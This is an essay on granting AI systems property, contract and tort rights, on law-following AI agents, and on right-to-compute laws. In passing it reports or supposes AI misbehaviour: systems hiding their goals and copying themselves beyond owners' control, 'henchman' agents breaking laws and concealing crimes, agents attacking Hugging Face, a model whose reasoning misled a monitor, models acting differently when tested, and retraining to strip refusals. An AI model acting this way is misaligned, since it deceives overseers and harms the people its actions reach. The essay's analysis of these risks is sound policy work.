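Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AI agreed not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts, each small enough for a court to handle.

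An AI that cannot keep what it earns gains little from contracts, so it also needs property rights. It needs tort rights too, because if people could destroy it without paying damages, an offer of work would be a threat. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants because it could extract their wealth by threatening to prosecute them. Courts already protect the property and contracts of corporations, which are also not human and pursue aims that their customers may not share.

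They would deny AIs three rights that people take for granted. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly upset the balance of power. One with a right to reproduce could copy itself in seconds and outnumber humans. A right to privacy would make an AI's strength harder to judge, which would make war more likely because each side can overestimate its chances.

A system with money could also buy weapons or more computing power, and might become so strong that it would lose nothing by going to war. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack almost at once, so at worst rights delay the war. They admit that the later war could be harder to survive, so they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They also suggest building a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency,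 which would hurt AI much more than people.

The argument for granting AI systems these rights depends on the assumption that war between humans and AI systems is almost certain without them. If companies could control moderately powerful systems by monitoring them, granting those systems property rights might create a new danger.

### Who would pay for AI that owns itself

A company has less reason to spend billions training an AI system if it cannot keep what the system earns. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which also argues for property, contract and tort rights, suggests giving the developer a share of the system's earnings. Governments could tax the rest and redistribute the revenue.

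A related argument is that forced labour holds back economic growth. Forced workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and their owners may keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. Windfall Trust cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18 per cent. If free AI systems took half of all resources, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If rights raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year, the economy would reach that point in about 36 years.

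The comparison with serfs is weak in one respect, because training largely determines what an AI system tries to do, whereas a landlord could not make a serf enjoy working for nothing. People would also have to keep their half of the economy for those 36 years.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that letting AI systems keep their wages would give developers a commercial reason to make them safer. A developer would recover the cost of training a system only if the system chose to pay it back, so developers would try hard to build systems that share their goals. But the proposal depends on some systems wanting money for themselves, because the threat of losing property would not deter a system that handed over everything it earned.

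It is far from certain that the threat of losing money would deter AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to find out how their test worked. The threat would deter such an agent only if it had goals that lasted beyond the test and that money could help it achieve.

### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI systems could do every job better than people, they would still have reason to trade with them, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Her accountant takes an hour but charges only $300, so she hires him although she is faster.

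An AI can copy itself, so it has no shortage of time, but each copy needs chips and electricity. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of chips. It would do better to pay people to look after its machines than to use computing power to control robots. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could pay them in things that cost it little.

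If the AI were short of energy instead, people would compete with it for something they need to survive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it might then seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the shortage, for example by developing nuclear fusion.

Even where comparative advantage holds, it shows only that trade at some wage benefits both sides, not that the wage would buy enough food. If running a robot cost an AI ten cents an hour, the AI would pay a person no more than that for the same work. People who owned land or shares could live on the income, but only if the AI respected their ownership even though it needed nothing from them.

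### Why AI owners might protect human property

Assadi argues that AI systems with property would have a reason to protect everyone's property, even if human labour were worthless. If a group of AI systems seized everything people owned, every other AI system would wonder whether it might be next. Owners who feared confiscation would stop investing, and the economy would shrink.

Assadi's example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states could change the constitution to take that wealth and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain mainly because such a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere, though some Americans also care about Alaskans. He adds that when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation after 1918 and requisitioned crops, the economy did so badly that Lenin retreated within a few years.

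The argument fails if AI systems can agree on a different rule that protects them and leaves people out. Assadi considers three such rules:

- A single AI system might own everything because it had far outgrown all the others. He puts the chance of a sudden leap in capability, driven by AI improving its own software, at 5 to 10 per cent. Otherwise he expects AI to enter the economy gradually, alongside people.
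- Only systems with superhuman skill at coordinating might keep their property. Assadi replies that even rational parties hide information and struggle to bind themselves to promises. AI systems couldn't solve this just by showing one another their code, because nobody can read a neural network's intentions from it.
- All AI systems might keep their property while humans lost theirs. He thinks this division would be more tempting if AI systems had no rights, since slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people.

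The third rule is the most worrying, because owners have often taken property from one group without losing confidence that their own was safe. The United States removed the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, and settlers went on buying and selling farms. Assadi argues that the removal harmed the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American treaties and the wars with them became worse. But it did not ruin the American economy. He also grants that British settlers in Tasmania probably gained by taking everything from a people with no authorities to negotiate with.

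Assadi expects humans to be safer than the Tasmanians were if AI develops gradually and shares a legal system with them. He compares AI to Amazon and humans to a man selling ice cream on the beach, who is safe although Amazon is vastly better organised. But the ice-cream seller can call police who are stronger than Amazon's security guards, so the comparison shows only that unequal parties can live peacefully under a state.

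### Whether people without economic power could keep the vote

In the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the argument to human wealth in general. He argues that once AI outcompetes people at work, people will have only what the law gives them. Shares in a vastly richer economy are worth something only if companies still pay dividends, and a basic income requires a government that can still collect taxes. He therefore wants AI systems to gain more by staying within existing institutions than by leaving them.

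Patel thinks people can offer AIs good terms because people start with the computers, the capital and most of the physical labour. An AI that left to build its own economy would fall behind competitors that rented factories from humans. He also warns that excessive rules or taxes could drive growth to a country with almost no controls.

His model for the long run is how workers support pensioners. He estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes give about a fifth of their income to older people. Few would voluntarily give strangers that much, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw.

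Pensioners, however, can vote, and most taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. Patel pointed out that the US government still governs Apple, although nobody who wrote its laws in the 1780s imagined such a company. A reader commenting on Patel's post replied that people still did most of the work throughout that time, so the government always needed them. The reader also argued that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, and cited the European aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues fear this loss of leverage over rulers.

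Patel's post offers no direct answer, though the history of aristocrats supports him a little. Many aristocrats kept their estates long after they lost control of parliament, under governments that other people elected. Those governments also taxed some of the estates out of existence.

The danger would grow if AI systems became citizens. In a country with 200 million human voters, humans would be in the minority if 201 data centres each ran a million AI voters. The AI majority could then vote to abolish humans' property rights, legally and without violence.

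Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about whether AI systems should vote. They note that immigrants and foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without being able to vote, and that governments seldom tax them into ruin because everyone would lose the benefits of trade. This is reassuring about how a human majority might treat AI systems, but systems that owned most of the country's wealth could pay lobbyists and buy newspapers without voting. Salib and Goldstein therefore also suggest forbidding AI systems to buy political influence. Such a ban would be hard to keep in place if politicians depended on those systems for most tax revenue.

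### Whether freedom would make AI honest

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett makes a case for legal freedom that depends less on distant wealth. He expects the first AI systems with independent goals to be too weak to take over the world. Their owners could change or delete them at any time, so a system whose goals differed from its owner's would have a strong reason to hide those goals, and might try to copy itself to computers outside the owner's control. If the law let it pursue its own goals openly, it would have less to gain from deception.

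Barnett would keep other controls on AI. He regards giving AI systems rights as a precaution with little downside, because a system that shared human goals could give its income away.

A commenter replied that, by the same logic, we could stop burglars from sneaking around at night by handing them our money. Wherever the law draws a line, a system that would gain by crossing it has a reason to look for a way to cross it unnoticed. AI systems don't get sick, so a system that is allowed to own property but not to release a pandemic will still consider releasing one if that would make it richer.

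Barnett replied that the number of systems with a reason to cheat depends on the rules. Suppose a system of roughly human ability wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, it risks being shut down and making none, whereas with property rights it can buy a paperclip factory. He conceded that the argument fails for a system that values theft or destruction for its own sake, but thought few possible systems have such goals. In a world with millions of AI systems, though, a few with such goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe, as might the few people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

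The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. If being caught means losing everything, the AI's expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now. The crime raises its expected wealth unless the chance of being caught is at least 50 per cent. If the crime would multiply its wealth by ten, that chance has to be at least 90 per cent. An AI with no property and no protection from deletion has even less reason to hold back, since it risks nothing it could otherwise expect to keep. Rights therefore make punishment effective, but only if somebody can find the culprit.

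Barnett also drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war between rational parties results from failed bargaining, since both would do better to agree on the likely outcome and avoid the losses of fighting. The commenter pointed out that the bargain might be extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a pathogen, then demand more five minutes later. A state normally arrests extortionists, and trade does not replace its power to do so.

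### Whether a liberal order can avoid settling values

Liberal institutions let people with incompatible beliefs live under the same law without deciding whose beliefs are right. A devout baker and an atheist can do business all their lives without caring much about each other. This works partly because neither is strong enough to dominate everyone else, each has something the other wants, and death limits how long anyone can hold power.

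None of this is necessarily true of AI systems. If people had nothing to sell and could not defend themselves, they would survive only if powerful AI systems cared about them or still found it useful to respect their rights. Liberalism leaves open whose values should prevail, and people's survival would then depend on the answer.

Patel considers it naive to rely on making every AI love humanity forever. He says Peru would prepare for a negotiation with China by looking for a deal that rewarded China for keeping its promises and penalised it for breaking them, not by trying to make each Chinese leader fall in love with Peru. The reader who objected to Patel's view of political power replied that getting AI to care about what people want is still obviously a good idea.

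The case for rights is strongest for AI systems whose values developers have only partly got right and whose power is still limited, because incentives and values can then support each other. Systems that cared deeply about people would hardly need property as a reason to behave well, and owning property would not restrain an AI that could kill everyone at no risk to itself. If developers learned to make AI respect property on principle, they could presumably make it respect the law against murder in the same way, without using property as an incentive.

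### Who would enforce the contracts

In Salib and Goldstein's model of a sale, the court reduces the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, but only if it can make the cheat obey. If the cheat is stronger than the court, his payoff returns to 5 and the sale is again a prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes made this objection to covenants not backed by force, and it applied in thirteenth-century Iceland, where the leading families were stronger than the courts.

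As long as each AI system is weaker than the state, giving AI systems private-law rights would probably strengthen the state's control of adjudication. A person injured by an AI agent now has to find its owner. If the agent had its own property, a court could seize that property to pay the victim. An agent with a grievance could also sue instead of running away. But these rights presuppose the state's monopoly. They work only if police can enforce a judgment against an AI system, judges are willing to enforce one against a company on an AI system's behalf, and governments obey those judges, as the US government obeyed Judge Lin's order in the Anthropic case.

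Salib and Goldstein give a second explanation of how law could work if judges had less power over the parties. Law sets shared expectations, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and each side follows it because it expects the other to. An AI that ignored judgments would also lose future customers. But a very powerful AI, unlike a medieval merchant, might not need to trade.

If many AI systems owned property, they would have a reason to help the court and the police against one that stole. This seems the best hope of enforcing a contract against an AI that no human force could overcome, and it fits Assadi's argument that owners protect one another. But the state would then depend on AI systems, as Weber's rulers depended on soldiers and officials. The AI systems might readily enforce the law against a thief but refuse to enforce a tax that paid for human pensions.

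Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AI will eventually both be so powerful that war between them is unthinkable, as it may be between superpowers. Superpowers keep the peace without a common government, and none has a monopoly on force over the others. If the proposal leads to a similar balance between humans and AI, the state's monopoly would last only until AI systems became strong enough to bargain with it as equals.

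## Proposals to bind AI by law and to protect private ownership of it

Property rights would make an AI system obey the law by giving it something to lose. Developers could instead try to build systems that obey the law even without that incentive. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and requiring people to design agents that comply with those duties. Supporters of another liberal tradition distrust any plan that lets officials decide what people's computers may do, and want the law to protect the freedom to own and run powerful AI.

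### Agents that break the law for their owners

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal, the person it works for, and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal. A henchman would still avoid crimes that the police could easily trace to its principal, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a police stop would be far worse for him than arriving late.

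An AI agent that broke the law on someone's behalf would in some ways be a better accomplice than a human. It would not testify in return for a lighter sentence, its owner could erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes even from the person it acted for, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for such agents, partly from ordinary people who wouldn't mind if an agent broke the law in minor ways.

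The law can hold an AI agent's principal liable, and supporters of binding AI by law do not object to that. But liability works only if someone notices the offence, proves that the agent caused the harm, and finds a defendant who can pay. It is especially weak in government, because American law shields the state and its officials from many lawsuits.

In their example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. The warden punishes him for disrespect by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. If the warden is human, he can sue her for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages for her. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the agent, because it isn't a "person" under the statute. He also can't sue the staff, because the agent deceived them, or the state, because it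 is immune.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that Congress could close this gap by letting people sue the government for what its agents do. This would compensate the prisoner but wouldn't stop a ruler who doesn't fear lawsuits. In another of their examples, a president orders military AI agents to kill an election opponent, and they hack the opponent's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey such an order. Law-following agents would also refuse it, which would replace some of the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to escape by automating their armies.

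### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties but few or no rights, the reverse of a young child, who has many rights and few duties. An agent would be a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat its actions as its own and judge whether they broke its duties. Critics object that software is only a tool, and that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

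Legal duties for AI agents could be useful even if the agents don't fear punishment, because whoever builds or deploys an agent would have to make sure that it met them. The law already treats companies this way. Besides fining a company for an offence, a state grants charters only for lawful purposes, expects directors to watch for lawbreaking, and can dissolve a company that keeps offending.

Many offences depend on what the offender intended. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions or its written reasoning. Or the court could ignore intent and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. The incidents of 2026 support that last test. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors. An agent could follow every law it thought applied and still break into a real company,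 if it had wrongly concluded that the company was fictional.

### Which laws an agent should follow

O'Keefe and colleagues don't want AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They care much more about obedience to the constitution and laws against murder than to laws against jaywalking, and they would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. They are most confident that agents exercising government power should have to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. They are unsure what the law should require of private users.

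They prefer law to a developer's own moral values because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This partly answers Ben Thompson's complaint that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's unelected chief executive, was setting limits for the military. But it would not satisfy Amodei, who feared that much of what people would call mass surveillance is legal.

An agent that follows the law will follow unjust laws too. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that in an autocracy such agents could report dissidents and prevent acts of resistance, which would make a despotic Leviathan harder to escape. Democracies also have unjust laws, which is a good argument for binding agents to only a short list of laws. In 1955, an agent driving a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, would have had to order Rosa Parks out of her seat if it were bound by every local rule. An agent bound only by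 the constitution and the most serious criminal laws would have had much less reason to, and the courts struck down the city's bus segregation the following year.

Countries' laws can also conflict. Suppose an American court orders a company to hand over a customer's messages, but the country where they are stored forbids it. The company's AI agent cannot obey both. If agents followed only the law of their operator's home country, operators would move to wherever the law was weakest, and if agents followed the strictest rule in force anywhere, the most repressive government would set the limits for everyone. Most countries forbid murder, fraud and breaking into computers, so a list of prohibited acts confined to crimes like these would avoid many conflicts.

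### Who decides what the law means

Even a short list leaves hard cases. An agent that relied on its own reading of an unclear law might reach conclusions that no lawyer would accept, then act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some accurate predictions, such as a prediction that a judge would rule in its favor if bribed.

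In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the government's AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could get around their refusals by declaring an order lawful. Dean Ball saw the same weakness in the "all lawful use" clause that the Department of War demanded from Anthropic. If agents could reject the president's interpretation, a developer might be able to override an elected official through the way it trained them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept the president's interpretations.

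Judges could also gain too much power, because one district judge's ruling might change how every AI agent behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to several judges chosen at random from around the country. That would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but each ruling would still affect millions of agents.

### Whether developers can build such agents

OpenAI's published rules for its models already require them to comply with applicable laws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face anyway, though the main model responsible was internal and may not have had the same training. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, notes that obeying the law is not among the absolute limits in the document that guides Anthropic's Claude.

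Kolt cites unpublished projects from his own laboratory in which telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improved its behaviour. OpenAI also found that its agents were far less likely to attack computers when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

An agent that passes a test of lawfulness may still break the law later. AI models can often recognize when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. More capable agents might also avoid obvious offences while committing others that people cannot detect. Kolt thinks AI systems may have to inspect one another, though he sees some risk in this.

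### Separate bundles of rights and duties

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties, and Salib and Goldstein would give them property, contract and tort rights as well. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that no single package will suit every AI system. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. Property already works this way, since a person may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI system could likewise be subject to penalties without having a vote.

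Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. Like Chaffer and colleagues, they compare such an agent to a ship that a court can seize. They suggest a court could take the agent's money or "arrest" its core software. The agent would first need an address, a stable identity through which people could find it and hold it to its obligations. A public register or a cryptographic identifier might provide one.

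Other systems might need rights more than duties. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognizing it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues think a community might one day feel similarly about an AI system that had preserved its language and history for generations. The community could then protect the system without settling whether it was conscious.

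This approach is flexible, but what is useful to one party can harm another. A company might want an agent with almost no money to be a legal person, so that victims would have to sue the agent instead of the company. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the agent to hold enough money or insurance, or by keeping the company liable too. Many shipowners register their ships in countries with lax rules, and owners of AI agents could do the same if each country assigned its own bundle.

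### What AI lawmaking could do to the law

All these proposals assume that people will keep making the law that binds AI. Kolt expects that AI agents will also use the law, by making contracts and bringing lawsuits, and will eventually write, interpret and enforce it. A city in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally.

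Kolt sees several ways in which highly capable agents could make law a worse guide to conduct:

- New rules might appear so quickly that people could not know what the law was at a given time.
- Judgments might rest on reasoning that no human could follow.
- A rule might demand precautions against more risks than any human could monitor.
- Rules that changed constantly to fit circumstances would no longer be general or public. Kolt regards rules of this kind as arbitrary power rather than law.

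These dangers weaken one of the main arguments for a state monopoly on force, that people can foresee official force and avoid it. Legislatures could fairly easily deal with the speed of new rules by delaying each one until humans had voted on it and had time to learn it. Unintelligible law is a harder problem, because humans could vote for a rule without understanding what it would do.

Kolt also worries that the agents drafting laws and the agents judging cases might run on the same model. A bias in that model would then affect both, and a court would be less likely to catch the legislature's mistakes. An agent might even write lenient rules for its own activities, such as cryptocurrency trading.

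Bullock and colleagues think strict enforcement might at least expose badly written laws. Kolt fears that such enforcement could prevent reform, because people who challenged a law might be punished before a court heard them. AI enforcement would also give great power to whichever company or government controlled the agents.

Training AI agents to follow the law would protect people much less if AI agents wrote the laws. Agents might also do great harm without breaking any law. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's financial data and laws, then telling it to maximize profit legally. Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people might never notice.

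### The case for private AI

Libertarians and "cypherpunks", activists who use cryptography to protect privacy, see the government as the main danger. They would rather rely on technology that physically limits what officials can do, as encryption does, than on officials' obedience to the law. If only the recipient has the key to a message, a government that orders the phone company to hand the message over gets unreadable text.

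Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* applies this view to AI. It quotes Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who said in 2012 that people cannot trust a government to carry out the policies it announces. He wanted them to have cryptographic tools "that we control as a sort of use of force". Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, advises designers to leave no "head that the state can point a gun at". Officials can threaten an AI company's chief executive or demand its records, but they have no similar hold over thousands of people who run their own copies of a model.

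Hugging Face's experience partly supports this argument, since the company had to fall back on an open-weight model to analyse the attack on its servers. Someone who wanted to challenge a decision by an official's AI system might also need a model that the government couldn't switch off.

The Reason article opposes both new regulation and government control of AI, and wants developers to build respect for liberty into their models instead. These aims are hard to reconcile because anyone with a model's weights, including a government, can retrain it to remove the values its developer gave it. The article also warns readers not to trust any individual or company to protect their liberty indefinitely, but its proposal depends on the companies that train the models.

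Encryption is a less reassuring precedent than it might seem, because a capable AI model could help someone commit a crime, whereas encryption can hide one.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana was the first American state to turn this view into law. Its governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any government restriction on people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to government action.

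The definition of computational resources covers almost anything that processes information, including hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it probably includes model weights. The act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
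- preventing nuisances caused by data centres

None of the four items on the list mentions weapons or mass casualties, but the list is not exhaustive. A court would surely accept preventing an epidemic as a compelling interest. The state would still have to prove that its restriction was necessary and that no milder one would work.

The act binds state and local government but does not affect federal law. It also requires anyone who uses AI to help run critical infrastructure to write a risk policy, though only after deploying the system. An earlier draft before the Montana Legislature would have required the ability to shut such systems down. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* describes this requirement as part of the law, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

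Other states have moved more slowly. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). A proposed state constitutional amendment failed in January. As summarized in Bill Sponsor's *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6* (2026), it provided that the right to use computation "shall not be infringed", the phrase the US Constitution uses for the right to bear arms. Mackinac Center also reported bills in Ohio and South Carolina. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, included a right to compute in its 2026 proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

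### Private arms and private models

Americans who defend private gun ownership usually argue that people need to protect themselves when the police are too far away, and that an armed population is hard to tyrannise. James Madison made the second argument in 1788. He estimated that a federal army could have at most 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it if it threatened their liberty.

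Madison expected those citizens to fight in militias organised by their state governments, so his argument supports spreading force among many accountable bodies more than arming isolated individuals. The equivalent for AI might be for courts, state governments, universities and newspapers to run their own capable models.

Opponents of private arms reply that guns kill many more people in murders, suicides and accidents than they save from tyrants, and that rifles would not stop a modern army. Private force can also oppress people. Colombia's armed groups have used drones to tighten their control over territory, and Iceland's private protectors eventually fought one another for the whole country.

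Private AI is easier to defend than private gun ownership in one respect. A gun restrains a government only by threatening to hurt someone, whereas a private model can help a citizen appeal against a tax bill or find spyware on a phone. But private AI is harder to defend in another respect, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for free, and nobody can recall all the copies.

In 2008 the US Supreme Court upheld a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence, but it also recognised a tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual weapons". Noah Smith's point that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs fits that tradition. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, because the same model may be usable for self-defence or for mass destruction, depending on what its owner asks it to do.

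### Where the liberty to own should end

One place to draw the line is where a private owner could do far more harm with AI than any court could make him pay for, because the state then has a strong reason to act before the harm occurs. A driver who injures someone can usually pay, because the law makes him carry insurance. But a man with $100,000 who uses a private model to cause $1 billion of damage can pay for only 0.01 per cent of it.

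Almost any general technology could contribute to a disaster, so the state should need more than potential harm to restrict private ownership of a model. It should also have evidence that the model makes the disaster substantially more likely and that restrictions elsewhere would not work as well. In biology, for example, it could check orders for synthetic DNA without restricting anybody's computer. By this test, people should have been free to own the models of mid-2025, because those models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

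Attacks on software are a harder case because there are no materials to guard. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by several months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities in early 2027. A ban on private copies would take a defensive tool from companies such as Hugging Face, and one country's ban would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing weights. Delaying publication seems easier to justify than a ban, provided software makers use the time to fix flaws.

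Montana's standard is close to this test, since it also requires necessity and a search for milder measures. They differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Making the state prove its case is sensible when it can learn from small accidents, but with a danger like Bostrom's engineered germ, there might be no conclusive proof until the catastrophe happens.

### Which threats each proposal answers

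| Threat | Agents that follow the law | Private ownership of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with powerful weapons | Helps if users cannot remove the training | Arms more attackers, and some defenders |
| A ruler with obedient machines | Agents refuse illegal orders | Citizens keep tools that officials cannot switch off |
| A company that outgrows the state | The company's models put the law first | Helps only if private models are nearly as capable |
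| Agents that act without authority | Fewer attacks if the training works | More agents that nobody monitors |

Bundles of rights and duties mainly help with agents that have no owner to sue. They do little about the other threats.

The two approaches in the table support each other as safeguards against a ruler who gives illegal orders. A government whose AI agents refused such orders would be less dangerous, and citizens with their own AI could check whether the agents had refused. O'Keefe and colleagues' firmest proposals concern government, so a state could adopt them without restricting what people own. They also warn that strictly limiting private possession "could create risks of its own".

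### Enforcing lawfulness on private copies

The two approaches conflict when a private user wants an agent without legal restraints. He can further train a law-following open-weight model on examples of the behaviour he wants until it stops refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues list one option of making it an offence to knowingly possess such an agent. To enforce that, the police would have to search private computers for software that looks much like any other. In Montana, a state law of this kind would also have to pass the strict test in the Right to Compute Act, though a federal law would not.

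A second means of control would be chips that run only agents certified as law-following by an approved body, much as Apple controls which apps an iPhone can install. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the government to use such chips for its own agents. If the law required them in every computer, the certifying body could decide which AI anyone was allowed to run. Snowden fears that a state could coerce a central body of this kind.

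A milder option is to leave ownership alone and restrict an agent's dealings with people other than its owner. Agents could carry an identifier showing that they had passed a test of lawfulness, and government agents could refuse to deal with any that lacked one. Banks and shops might do the same, so the owner would keep his private model, but it would have trouble opening an account or signing a contract. Car registration works somewhat like this, since in many places a person may drive an unregistered car on his own land but not on a public road.

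This would be useful against fraud and would make it harder for an ownerless agent to earn money. It would do much less against a break-in, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to agree to deal with him. Against such attacks, a state that allows private copies has to rely on better defences and on finding the attacker afterwards.
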